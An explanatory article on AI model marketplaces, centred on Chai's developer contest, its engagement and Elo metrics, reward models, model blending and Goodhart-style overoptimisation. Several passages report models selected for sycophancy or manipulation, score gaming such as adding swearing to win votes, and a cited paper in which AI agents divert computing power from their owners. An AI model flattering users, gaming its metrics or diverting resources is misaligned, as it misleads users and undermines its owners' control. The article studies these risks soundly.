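# AI model marketplaces where outside developers compete on user engagement and ratings

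## How a marketplace for outside developers' models works

A model marketplace is a platform that serves its users AI models made by outside developers, who are people or firms it does not employ. It ranks the models, sends them traffic or pays for them according to how users behave. Most developers start with a base model, a general language model that anyone can download, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen data so that it behaves differently, for example more like a character in a novel. Most importantly, the platform gives developers an audience, which they would lack on their own.

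The clearest example is Chai, an app where people talk to AI characters for company and entertainment. Its maker, Chai Research, launched a platform for outside developers in April 2023. By January 2024, developers had submitted 1,211 models, according to the company's white paper *Chaiverse* (2024).

### From submission to reward

One of Chai Research's engineers describes a model's path through the system in the company's *Chai Prize*. The developer fine-tunes a base model, usually one of Meta's Llama models, uploads it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and submits it to Chai with a single command. Chai's servers download the model, run some basic checks, convert it to a format that loads quickly, and start it on a cluster of graphics processors. A stress test then checks that the model answers fast enough. The engineers designed the system so that developers would receive their first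 user feedback about five minutes after submitting.

Measurement starts when a user opens a conversation in the app's "beta mode" and agrees to share it. The system picks a model for that user, usually a recent submission. After some messages, or when the user leaves, the app asks for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. The developer can read both, along with the anonymised conversation. The page for Chai Research's submission software, *Chaiverse*, describes a later version in which users rate models in an "arena mode", the ratings feed a public leaderboard, and the company pays cash prizes based on leaderboard position. The developer downloads the leaderboard and the feedback, changes the model and submits it again.

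A platform can also reward developers by sending traffic to their models. Routing is the platform's choice of which submitted model answers a given user or message, and the 2024 white paper sketches a "controller" to make that choice. The controller would describe each model and each conversation by a short list of numbers, multiply the two lists term by term and add up the results. For example, if the numbers stand for role-play, creativity and information, a model at (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) and a conversation at (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) would score 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.49. The controller would look for the model with the highest score. Chai Research likens this to a recommender system such as YouTube's. As with a recommender, somebody has to decide what the controller should maximise, and the white paper treats that as an open question.

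### Which platforms count

A marketplace in the strict sense meets three conditions: outsiders can submit a model, not just instructions for someone else's; the platform serves that model to its ordinary users; and a user metric, a number drawn from those users' behaviour or votes, decides rank, traffic or pay. Chai meets all three. Most other platforms in this debate meet only some of them.

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, rewards models with public rank. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena tells users that it counts only votes cast while the names are hidden. It differs from a marketplace for outside developers because most of its models come from AI laboratories that already have customers, and Arena decides which models to add. In 2024 its founding group, LMSYS, called those decisions "rather ad-hoc" and said that they followed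 the community's perceived interest. Arena is still good evidence about marketplaces because its feedback loop is much the same. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a laboratory may test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. It receives the scores privately, along with conversation data to help it improve the model.

Stores of bots and models reward use directly. Poe, an app that gathers many companies' chatbots in one place, recommends bots to users and lets creators set a price for every message to their bot. Many of these bots are "prompt bots", written instructions laid over an existing model, so they fall outside the strict definition. Creators can also run a bot on their own fine-tuned model and collect a payout for every call, according to Poe's *How we cover your costs*, and these bots very nearly meet the definition.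 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, meets it, though for pictures rather than conversation. A quarter of what users spend on generating images goes to the creators of the models and other resources they used, according to Civitai's *Creator Compensation*. OpenAI's GPT Store does not meet the definition because its "GPTs" are customised versions of ChatGPT that need no coding, although OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced a plan to pay American builders by user engagement.

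Dippy, another companion app, does let outside developers enter fine-tuned role-play models in a contest, but the scores come from automated tests and include no user metrics. Impel Intelligence's *Dippy SN11* lists criteria such as the model's size, its speed and whether its replies are about as long as the messages they answer. The contest can therefore show the effects of open submission, but not what users reward.

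### What the user metrics measure

Engagement is how much people use a model. Chai Research calls it its "north-star metric" and calculates it from time on screen. In its white paper, the company acknowledges that the metric is noisy because changes to the app's interface also affect it. It therefore breaks engagement down into signals for individual messages: whether the user asked for a different reply, what rating the user gave, and how long the conversation continued afterwards.

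Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, give exact definitions. Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per conversation. For $n$ conversations, where $L_k$ is the number of user messages in the $k$-th, it is

$$\text{mean conversation length} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n}{n}.$$

Conversation length is quick and easy to measure, but it shows only that people kept typing, not why. When Irvine and colleagues delayed a chatbot's replies by one second without changing the words, mean conversation length fell by 3%; a two-second delay reduced it by 6%. Length is also a poor measure of whether a conversation helped the user. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a trial in which 107 people discussed their goals with a chatbot, later progress had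 almost no correlation with the number of messages (r = 0.01) and no reliable correlation with session length (r = 0.09). A long conversation may sometimes be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation among unusually heavy users, but a contest scored on length would favour whatever produced those messages.

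Retention is the share of new users who are still active a given number of days after joining. Chai usually measures it at day 30. It is harder to inflate with a single engrossing session than time spent is. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent as a measure of success but pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. People also return for reasons other than usefulness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed users of the companion app Character.AI, found that more intensive users were more likely to be using chatbots later, and that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The survey cannot prove that the chatbots caused the lower well-being, but its findings are reason enough not to treat retention as a measure of benefit.

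Retry rate is the fraction of replies that users asked the chatbot to generate again, so it identifies replies that plainly failed. Star ratings provide similar information. Chai asked for them on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they do little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. Irvine and colleagues trained models to predict the ratings and used them to choose replies. Selecting for three or more stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while selecting for four stars had no detectable effect.

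A pairwise vote is a user's choice between two models' answers to the same prompt. To turn votes into a ranking, statisticians commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

A model with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Both models answer the same prompt and the same voter judges both, so the comparison is fairer than one between averages from different crowds. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert ratings. But a vote records a first impression, so it misses errors the voter doesn't notice and advice that goes wrong a month later.

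For metrics that have no built-in comparison, platforms rely on A/B tests, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Random assignment matters because users at midnight differ from users at noon. The test shows that a model caused a change in the metric, but not whether the change was good for anyone.

The metrics also disagree with one another. Irvine and colleagues built three reward models, that is, models trained to predict which responses users will favour, and let each choose among candidate replies from the same chatbot. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and the last whether both would happen. Over thirty days the results, relative to a chatbot with no reward model, were these:

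| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Even so, the target that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Conversation length and retention are both measures of "engagement", but a contest scored on one would probably have had a different winner from a contest scored on the other.

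### The proxy problem

All these metrics are proxies for something the platform cannot observe, such as whether the model is good for the person using it. A metric can rise while the thing it stands for does not improve. The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Part of the problem is plain noise. Suppose a model's measured score is its true quality plus random error, both normally distributed and centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true quality of a model with measured score $\hat{x}$ is then

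$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If error varies as much as quality does, a winner that scores two points above average has an expected quality only one point above average. The winner of a large contest is usually worse than its score. It is still the best choice, because under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality.

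Gao and colleagues found something worse than that. People's judgments are expensive to collect, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human and called its verdicts the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the small ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. When the optimisation consisted of drawing $n$ replies and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

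$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance all the gain is gone. Simple noise of the kind just described cannot produce a fall, so the proxy must also have gone wrong in some more systematic way, at least for the extreme replies that heavy optimisation turns up.

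More data helps with noise, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of pairwise comparisons and $K$ is how far the model may move from its starting point. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power. The law fitted their experiments closely. They also observe that optimising a reward resembles choosing among random candidates on noisy feedback, which is similar to how a model contest works. Their theory, however, treats the comparisons as noisy measures of the true reward. If users favour something that does not serve them, more votes will not correct the error.

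How often that happens depends on the product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users whose own preferences conflict, such as someone who keeps scrolling but wishes they had stopped. It concludes that engagement is a good proxy for user benefit on some platforms and for some kinds of content, but a structurally bad one for others.

### Training one model and selecting among many

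A company can train a model on user feedback, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produces more of whatever scored well. Selection instead picks among candidates without changing any model, so only a behaviour that some candidate already has can win. A leaderboard selects among whole models, while the reward models in Chai's experiments selected among replies, usually choosing the best of four.

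Selection is in one sense milder than reinforcement learning, the training method Gao and colleagues tested. They measured the same rise and fall under both methods, but selection moves the outputs away from the original model more slowly. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies moves them about 6 units of divergence, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves them only about 10. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the distance builds up much faster.

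Optimization in a marketplace speeds up because developers revise their models. Chai Research points new entrants to models and datasets they can fine-tune, including past winners' solutions. Once each round's submissions start from the last round's winners, the contest as a whole begins to act like a training process, with developers making the changes that a training algorithm would make. This is an inference from the results of Gao and colleagues, who did not study contests, but the pattern is hard to avoid wherever entrants can see what won.

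Unlike a training algorithm, developers also know the scoring rule and can aim at it. Theoretical results on the effects are mixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can put effort into quality or tricks. If all users are alike and the content has some value to begin with, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. With two kinds of user, either method can be better for them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds a better outcome for people who can consult several AI providers, each misaligned in its own way. If some weighted mix of the providers' aims matches the user's, strategic competition can give the user the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model.

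Some people think these contests find better models than one company would, because many developers try many things and users keep what works. Others think they select for manipulation and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Still others think the competition is sound but rewards the wrong metric, which platforms should replace.

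## Chai's contest: prizes for the models that users talk to most

Before it ran a contest, Chai was a service that hosted small chatbot programs. Anyone could send in a script, and Chai would run it for users. William Beauchamp set it up while running an algorithmic trading firm. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview from early 2025, he recalls writing a news bot and a recipe bot that nobody wanted. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it.

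The programmers Beauchamp knew had no interest in writing more bots, but the app's users did. Chai let them choose a bot's name and picture and write its description, and GPT-J, a free language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), generated its replies. Users create the characters and contest entrants supply the models that play them, so an entrant's model may have to play a spaceship captain in one conversation and a playground bully in the next.

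Beauchamp opened the lower layer to outsiders because of how he thought AI would develop. He compares the large laboratories to the Encyclopaedia Britannica and his own plan to Wikipedia. He also points to financial markets, where many trading firms each specialise in one kind of trade. Chai opened its developer platform on 4 April 2023. It first called the contest Guanaco, and later Chaiverse; the original submission package is named "chai-guanaco". At the time, Chai Research had fewer than ten people, about a million daily users and a cluster of 700 graphics processors, and it wanted a system that three engineers could maintain.

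The contest has since begun accepting more kinds of entries. According to Chai Research's page for the newer package, developers can enter a language model with their own prompt, a blend of several models, or a reward model that chooses among other models' replies.

### How Chai scores an entry

In 2023 the feedback was a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. By early 2025 Chai had moved to pairwise votes. Most of the app's star ratings were already the maximum, so replies were often tied. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because the voter has to choose between two replies, even if both would get four stars.

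Chai turns the votes into an Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess and is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, though Beauchamp does not give Chai's exact constants. He told Latent Space that a model needs about 5,000 completions for an accurate ranking. If each completion produced one independent vote, the margin of error on a model's win rate would be about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 10 Elo points between closely matched models. That is precise enough to discard the bottom 80% of entries, which Beauchamp says are plainly bad, but less useful for ordering the few at the top, where the prizes are.

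Chai made the change mainly for speed. Beauchamp says voting cut the wait for results from 30 days with a retention test to about three hours, and that a team of five researchers went from testing about three models a week to at least 100.

A vote collected within three hours cannot show whether the user comes back next month, and Chai's own experiments had already found that conversation length, another quick measure, predicted retention poorly. The company's stated goal also changed. In January 2024 Chai Research's main metric was still engagement, but a year later Beauchamp called Elo "a fantastic north star". The later contest therefore rewards the model whose replies people prefer, which may not be the model they talk to most. Nearly all of the company's published evidence is about engagement and retention, and none of it shows that ranking models by preference and by engagement would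 give the same order.

Beauchamp also describes how easily a developer could win votes without improving a model. Users find it funny when a chatbot swears, he says, and he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to add swear words. He sees the problem as telling real improvements from superficial ones, and his answer is to keep gathering human feedback and make it more robust. Elsewhere in the interview he insists that nobody can trick consumers, though the swearing example suggests that a developer could trick them at least long enough to win a vote.

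Developers learn from the score. A newcomer's first model almost always does badly, with an Elo of perhaps 1,000 or 1,100. The next several submissions do no better, and then one idea works and the score jumps. The developer keeps that idea and tries another. Chai tells developers at least their score, and Beauchamp thinks that alone is enough for people to optimise against.

### What Chai has paid, and whether the contest still runs

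The advertised prize is $1 million, shared among developers at the top of the leaderboard. The known payments are much smaller. In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp said they totaled over $100,000 and had not motivated developers, who kept submitting at the same rate after being paid. The money did let them train larger models. One entrant, aged about 17, spent a $1,000 payment on a computer and sent Chai a photograph of it.

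This is an impression rather than an experimental result. Payments based on leaderboard position also go to people who were already working hard, so they are weak evidence of whether a prize attracts newcomers. Still, if Beauchamp is roughly right, cutting the prize would affect developers' behaviour less than changing the score would.

Most of the winners are unknown. Chai Research's package page links to past winning solutions but does not name the winners or list any payments. In April 2026 the page still advertised the $1 million prize and explained how to enter, but this is weak evidence that the contest was still running. The page gives no closing date, and its text may be old, since its figure of 1.4 million daily users matches what the company was reporting in early 2025.

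By September 2026, Chai Research was reporting on its hiring page that it had served 51,000 different language models, and it described the models on its cluster as "in-house". Chai probably kept the system it built for the contest and now uses it mainly to test its own models. It is unclear whether the company still pays outside developers.

Chai's total rose from 1,211 models in January 2024 to over 7,000 later that year and 51,000 in 2026. Only the first figure clearly counts outside developers' submissions. The later ones may include in-house models, and a staff that tests 100 models a week adds more than 5,000 a year by itself.

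### Choosing among candidate replies

The most detailed evidence about Chai's methods concerns the reward models that the company built itself to pick which reply the user sees. Irvine and colleagues, who worked at or with Chai, trained these models on 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot's reply.

Nobody had to label these by hand, because users' behaviour supplied the labels. Under the first rule, a reply counted as good if the conversation continued after it. The researchers could set how many further messages that required, and two worked better than one. Under the second rule, a reply was good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The third used star ratings, where users had given them. The reward model then learned to estimate

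$$R(r) = P(\text{reply } r \text{ is good} \mid \text{the conversation so far}).$$

Chai uses best-of-$N$ sampling, which means the app shows the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts. It shows each reply all at once rather than word by word because it cannot compare drafts until they are finished.

Irvine and colleagues mostly used four drafts per reply. Using eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling also doubled the computing cost, and slower replies put users off. By early 2025, Chai was generating sixteen drafts for every reply, Beauchamp told Latent Space.

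The researchers tested each version by randomly assigning live users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. They measured conversation length for at least 12 hours, and continued if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. Few studies of chatbots include randomised experiments this large on people using the product for their own reasons.

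Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% with 24 million examples. Making the model ten times larger added only about 5 points. This gives a platform a strong reason to want more users, since they produce the data.

One of the tests bears directly on the value of outsiders' work. Irvine and colleagues compared their own fine-tuned version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version of the same base model that another group had fine-tuned and published. The results, relative to Chai's own version with no reward model, were these:

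| System | Change in mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| Pygmalion | +16.4% |
| Chai's version with a reward model | +36.9% |
| Pygmalion with a reward model | +54.3% |

The outside developers' fine-tuning beat Chai's, but the platform's reward model added more than twice as much as the better fine-tuning did. The two gains are roughly additive. Outside developers can do the fine-tuning on their own, but the reward model depends on records of what millions of users did. Normally only the platform has such records, although in this case the researchers released their data.

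The reward model trained on regenerations improved retention far more than conversation length. The regeneration rate fell by almost the same amount whichever target the researchers used: by 8.7% for continuation, 7.9% for regenerations and 8.2% for both. Something other than fewer bad replies must therefore explain why users of the model trained on regenerations came back, but the experiment does not show what it was.

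Gains in conversation length do not convert into gains in retention at a fixed rate, which the paper's summary obscures. It reports that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of over 30% in retention, but the group with the 30.3% rise in retention had conversations only 16.8% longer. The paper is also unfinished in places, with the letter X where a few numbers should be. The experiments are still informative because the main tables are complete and give margins of error for most results.

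### Mixing models at random

A contest produces many models, and a platform then has to decide what to do with them. It could serve only the winner. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tried something almost as simple: each time the user sends a message, the system picks one of several models at random to answer it. If there are $N$ models, the chance of a given reply is the average of the chances that the individual models would give it:

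$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n(\text{reply} \mid \text{history}).$$

The history includes the other models' replies. If one model makes a joke, the joke is in the next model's input, and that model tends to continue in the same manner. The researchers believe that this lets the models pick up one another's strengths during a conversation. Only one model generates each reply, so the mixture costs no more to run than its members do on average.

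"Blending Is All You Need" tested a mixture of three models: Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters, Pygmalion, and a Chai model the same size as Pygmalion. It compared the mixture with each of its members and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper puts at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 had higher engagement than any of the small models alone. The mixture beat GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation.

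Careless reporting makes the size of the differences between the systems uncertain. The method description gives at least 10,000 users in each group, but the caption to the main chart gives 5,000. The text compares the systems on day 20, while the caption refers to day 30. The summary table has no margins of error, and its units cannot be the ones the formulas imply, because those would make the mixture's engagement more than a thousand times Pygmalion's within three weeks. The order of the systems is probably right, since the charts and the table show the same order for engagement.

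Another weakness of the comparison with GPT-3.5 is that it set models adapted to Chai's audience against a general assistant, so some of the advantage must come from the adaptation. Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and gave each one a reward model to select its replies. They describe no such treatment for GPT-3.5, which they could reach only through OpenAI's paid interface. The comparison between the mixture and its own members is better evidence that mixing helps, because all of them had the same treatment.

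If mixing does help, a leaderboard is an incomplete guide to which models a platform should serve, because it scores each model alone. A model with a modest score might add something that the top three lack. Chai later decided to accept blends as entries, which lets developers look for such combinations themselves.

### Routing and the 68% claim

Chai Research's white paper proposed a more ambitious use for the contest's models, in which a controller would match models to conversations. The controller would score each model $m$ for a conversation $C$ as $\text{score}(m \mid C) = \theta_m \cdot x_C$, where $\theta_m$ describes the model and $x_C$ the conversation. The score is easy to compute, but finding the numbers in $\theta_m$ is difficult.

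The controller could learn each model's qualities from users' behaviour, as YouTube does for videos. Nobody would have to decide in advance which qualities matter, but the system would need frequent retraining because a newly submitted model has no history. Alternatively, another language model, such as GPT-4, could grade each entry on chosen qualities like creativity or role-play. A new entry could then join at once, but the controller would have information only on the qualities that somebody thought to include. Chai suggested a weighted sum of regenerations, ratings and conversation length as a possible target for the controller. Because those signals behaved so differently in the earlier experiments, the choice of weights would strongly affect which models received traffic.

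According to the white paper, contest models raised engagement by 68% over GPT-3.5. This figure combines two gains. Over four months, Chai's in-house models reached day-30 engagement 20% above GPT-3.5's. A combination of the contest's top models then raised engagement by 40% over the in-house models (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68).

Only the second step involves the contest, so 40% is the relevant figure for outside developers, and even that may overstate their contribution. The contest models were combined, and the white paper does not state whether the in-house models were, so part of the gain could come from combining models. It also does not give the number of users or a margin of error. Because the white paper is a company's report of its own success, written to attract developers, it deserves less weight than the two papers.

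Chai acted on the result. In *Introducing*, a 2024 post, Chai Research announced that a model "directly obtained through community crowdsourcing" had become the default for all of the app's users, including people who had never chosen to try experimental models. The company reported gains over the previous model of 32% in intelligence, 47% in creativity and 55% in alignment, by which it meant respect for what the user intends. The post does not explain how Chai measured any of these.

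According to the same post, a new controller raised engagement by over 20%. But within about a year, Beauchamp told Latent Space that predicting which model a particular user would enjoy "turns out to be pretty expensive" and brings little improvement. Chai preferred to assign messages at random, for example by sending half to a clever model and half to a funny one.

He thinks this is because people's tastes are more alike than one would expect. Two users may disagree about whether a reply deserves seven or ten out of ten, but one rarely loves what the other finds dull. He adds that chatbots do not yet vary as much as YouTube videos do, so a recommender has less variety to choose from. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument for the marketplace, which was that many small teams would each build the best model for a particular purpose. If most users want similar things, a contest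 will tend to push its entrants towards one style, and specialists will struggle to find an audience.

### What Chai left out of its measurements

None of these experiments measured users' wellbeing. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, and they treat longer conversations and higher retention as success. Lu and colleagues go further and infer from higher retention that users find the mixture more "useful", though they didn't ask users whether it was. A user who came back on day 30 would count the same whether they returned for comfort, out of habit or from compulsion.

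This matters more for Chai than for an ordinary game because Chai's first success was a therapist bot, and Beauchamp says that users with depression or eating disorders have told the company that its chatbots help them. Some of them may well be right, but these messages come only from people who chose to write and can't show how other users are doing. Beauchamp also says that a typical session lasts 90 minutes and includes about 150 messages from the user. Chai was already tracking retention for 30 days in randomly assigned groups, and it could have asked those same groups a few questions about mood or loneliness. That would have cost little and tested whether the reward model that kept the most users also left them better off.

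### Users, staff and revenue

Chai has become a substantial business with few employees. In September 2026, Chai Research's hiring page reported 2 million daily users, 15 engineers, over 5,000 graphics processors and more than $55 million in funding from investors including the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

Chai AI (2026) announced in February that its annual recurring revenue had risen from $20 million to $58 million during 2025. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of subscription income over a year, so it can be well above what a growing company has collected. Chowdhry reported in *CHAI AI Surpasses $80 Million ARR At $2.4 Billion Estimated Valuation* that the figure passed $80 million at the end of March 2026. In July, while the app was going through Apple's App Store review, Chai AI (2026) put it at $100 million.

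The hiring page gives a lower figure, $87 million, which is probably older. It also reports growth of 228% over twelve months, which implies about $27 million a year earlier. That fits spring 2025 much better than autumn. All these numbers come from the company.

Beauchamp attributes Chai's growth to several causes, so it does not prove that the contest works. He gives much of the credit to the rapid testing of models, and says that users began to rate Chai above its rival Character.AI from October 2024. He also credits a new head of growth, a suspected cut in Character.AI's advertising after its founders left, and Chai's own advertising, which had reached $40,000 a day. At that rate, three days of advertising cost as much as Chai had paid outside developers since the contest began, roughly $100,000.

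## The case that user metrics find better models

People who favour model marketplaces think a model's users are its best judges, so competing for their approval should produce better models. William Beauchamp, Chai's founder, told Latent Space that he favours Elo scores because "the humans know what they want." Arena's founders hold much the same view. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". If this view is right, Chai's gains in engagement are evidence that its models got better.

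### What people's choices reveal

Economists make a similar argument about shopping. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. Someone who picks x when y costs the same or less reveals a preference for x. Their choices also have to be consistent, so they shouldn't pick y on another day when they can still afford x. A pairwise vote shows a preference unusually clearly because both replies are free and the voter sees them side by side.

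Without user metrics, someone other than the user has to judge a model's replies. A paid annotator has to guess what the user wanted, and won't have to rely on the answer. Beauchamp complains that "middle-aged men in Silicon Valley" train the AI that everyone else talks to. He also thinks that each test a company designs for itself takes it further from the problem it wants to solve. LMArena, as Arena was then called, described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress.

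Chai's experience with voice supports the case for user metrics. The company expected spoken replies to be its next big feature and spent three months building them. When it ran an A/B test, none of its metrics changed, and the team spent about a week looking for a bug that didn't exist. Only 10 to 15% of users tried the feature, and they used it for 10 to 15% of their time, so it changed about 2% of the overall experience. The test showed that the staff had misjudged what users wanted.

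Inferring that a model is good for users because they chose it requires assuming that they knew what they were getting and would still want it on reflection. That is reasonable for a role-play model, since nobody knows better than the user whether a story was fun. It is less reasonable for tax questions, which users ask because they don't know the answer. Supporters of user metrics can also cite evidence that users do not want more sycophancy, but users who dislike flattery may still fail to recognise it.

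### Questions that nobody has seen before

A fixed test loses value once its questions are public. Language models train on much of the internet, so they may have seen the questions and answers, and a high score may show only that they memorized the answers. LMSYS gives this as its main reason for live evaluation, in which people keep supplying new prompts. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), Arena's founders discuss making such evaluation a routine part of building a model, much as software companies test every change to their code.

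Fixed tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models reach the maximum score. Beauchamp says Chai has used such tests to get past particular obstacles, such as building a safety filter, but that its models max them out within about a month. A comparison between two replies has no maximum score, so it can still show a difference between models after both have become very good.

This is a strong argument that developers can't win by memorising answers, but they can still learn voters' tastes, which change much more slowly than voters' prompts. LMSYS evidently had a similar concern, since in 2024 it released only 20% of its voting data, partly to reduce the risk that models would overfit to the rest.

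### Many developers, many models

Beauchamp wanted to build a platform like YouTube, where anyone can post a video and the audience decides, rather than like Hollywood, where a film-maker first has to persuade a studio to pay. He noticed that people were already uploading hundreds of language models a day to Hugging Face but lacked users. Chai Research adds that small models are cheap to train and quick to revise, and that developers who use different data produce models with different strengths, such as storytelling or humour.

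A marketplace might find better models because the best of many entries is likely to beat the best of a few. If the quality of submitted models follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in entries adds less than the one before, but doubling the spread of quality doubles the best model's lead over the average. Variety in developers' approaches therefore matters more than the number of developers, and a single firm whose staff share the same ideas may struggle to match that variety.

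Competition may keep models different from one another, though this is less clear. Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that it does, because a producer gains little by offering what everyone else offers. He tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers no other player gives. A model that does well alone may add little in such a market if its answers are obvious.

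Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, reach a less encouraging result. In their theory, several platforms each choose one model from a shared pool, and users go to whichever platform suits them best. One of their examples has two platforms and two equally large groups of users:

| | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

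The platforms choose different models, so group A gets 0.90 and group B gets 0.80, for an average of 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84. Neither platform wants to switch back, because each earns half of 0.84, or 0.42, by sharing all the users, while a platform that returned to model 2 would win only group B and earn half of 0.80, or 0.40. Adding a model has left users slightly worse off on average, and group B bears the loss.

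Similar tastes make this kind of convergence more likely. Let $\rho$ be the smallest lead that one model has over its rivals with the largest group of users, and $\Gamma$ the largest gap between it and any rival with everyone else. Wei and colleagues show that it is stable for every platform to serve that one model if the largest group's share of users is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{1+2\Gamma/\rho}.$$

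When $\Gamma$ and $\rho$ are equal, two-thirds of users is enough. Beauchamp thinks people's tastes are similar, and guesses that Spotify would keep more than 85% of its users if it offered only its five most popular musicians. If that is also true of chatbots, the argument from variety is much weaker. Unlike the platforms in this theory, a marketplace can benefit from specialists by serving several models at once. To benefit fully, though, it has to send each user to the right model, and Chai found that this was expensive and helped little.

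### The freedom to leave

"You can't cheat consumers," Beauchamp says, because they can go elsewhere. Someone bored with Character.AI can try Chai, and then go back. App stores add to the pressure by ranking apps partly by retention and ratings, according to Beauchamp. He says that when Chai had server problems in 2024, new users found the app broken and left, and that an app that loses its ranking this way can take a long time to regain it.

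The risk of losing users puts more pressure on the platform than on the developer. Chai's users don't normally choose which submitted model answers them, so a user who dislikes one may leave the app. That affects the developer only if the score records the departure, which a 30-day retention test would do but Chai's three-hour votes do not.

Leaving a model also does little to prevent harm to other people. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from the work their owners want. Prices discourage this, because diversion makes useful computing scarcer and therefore more valuable. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares. That risk weakens the effect of prices, because it lowers the return on useful work more than it lowers the agent's reward for diverting. The paper is about firms and their agents,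 not chatbot users, but a similar problem arises when a user enjoys a model that harms somebody else.

### How competition could serve users when every provider is misaligned

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* offers an argument that doesn't require any provider to share the user's aims. A user, such as a doctor, has to choose an action $a$ (which drug to prescribe) without knowing the state of the world $y$ (what is wrong with the patient). Her utility is $u(a,y)$. Each of $k$ AI providers knows something about $y$ and has its own utility, $U_i(a,y)$, which also depends on what she does. In one version of the game, the providers commit to their models, and then she picks the one that serves her best.

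The theory requires that some weights $w_i \ge 0$ and some constant $c$ satisfy, for every action and state,

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The user's utility must be within $\varepsilon$ of a non-negative combination of the providers' utilities plus a constant. If it is, then in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, she gets at least the utility a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus $2\varepsilon$.

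The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs. Every drug has exactly one maker, so if all the makers take part, their biases cancel out when averaged, leaving only the doctor's aim.

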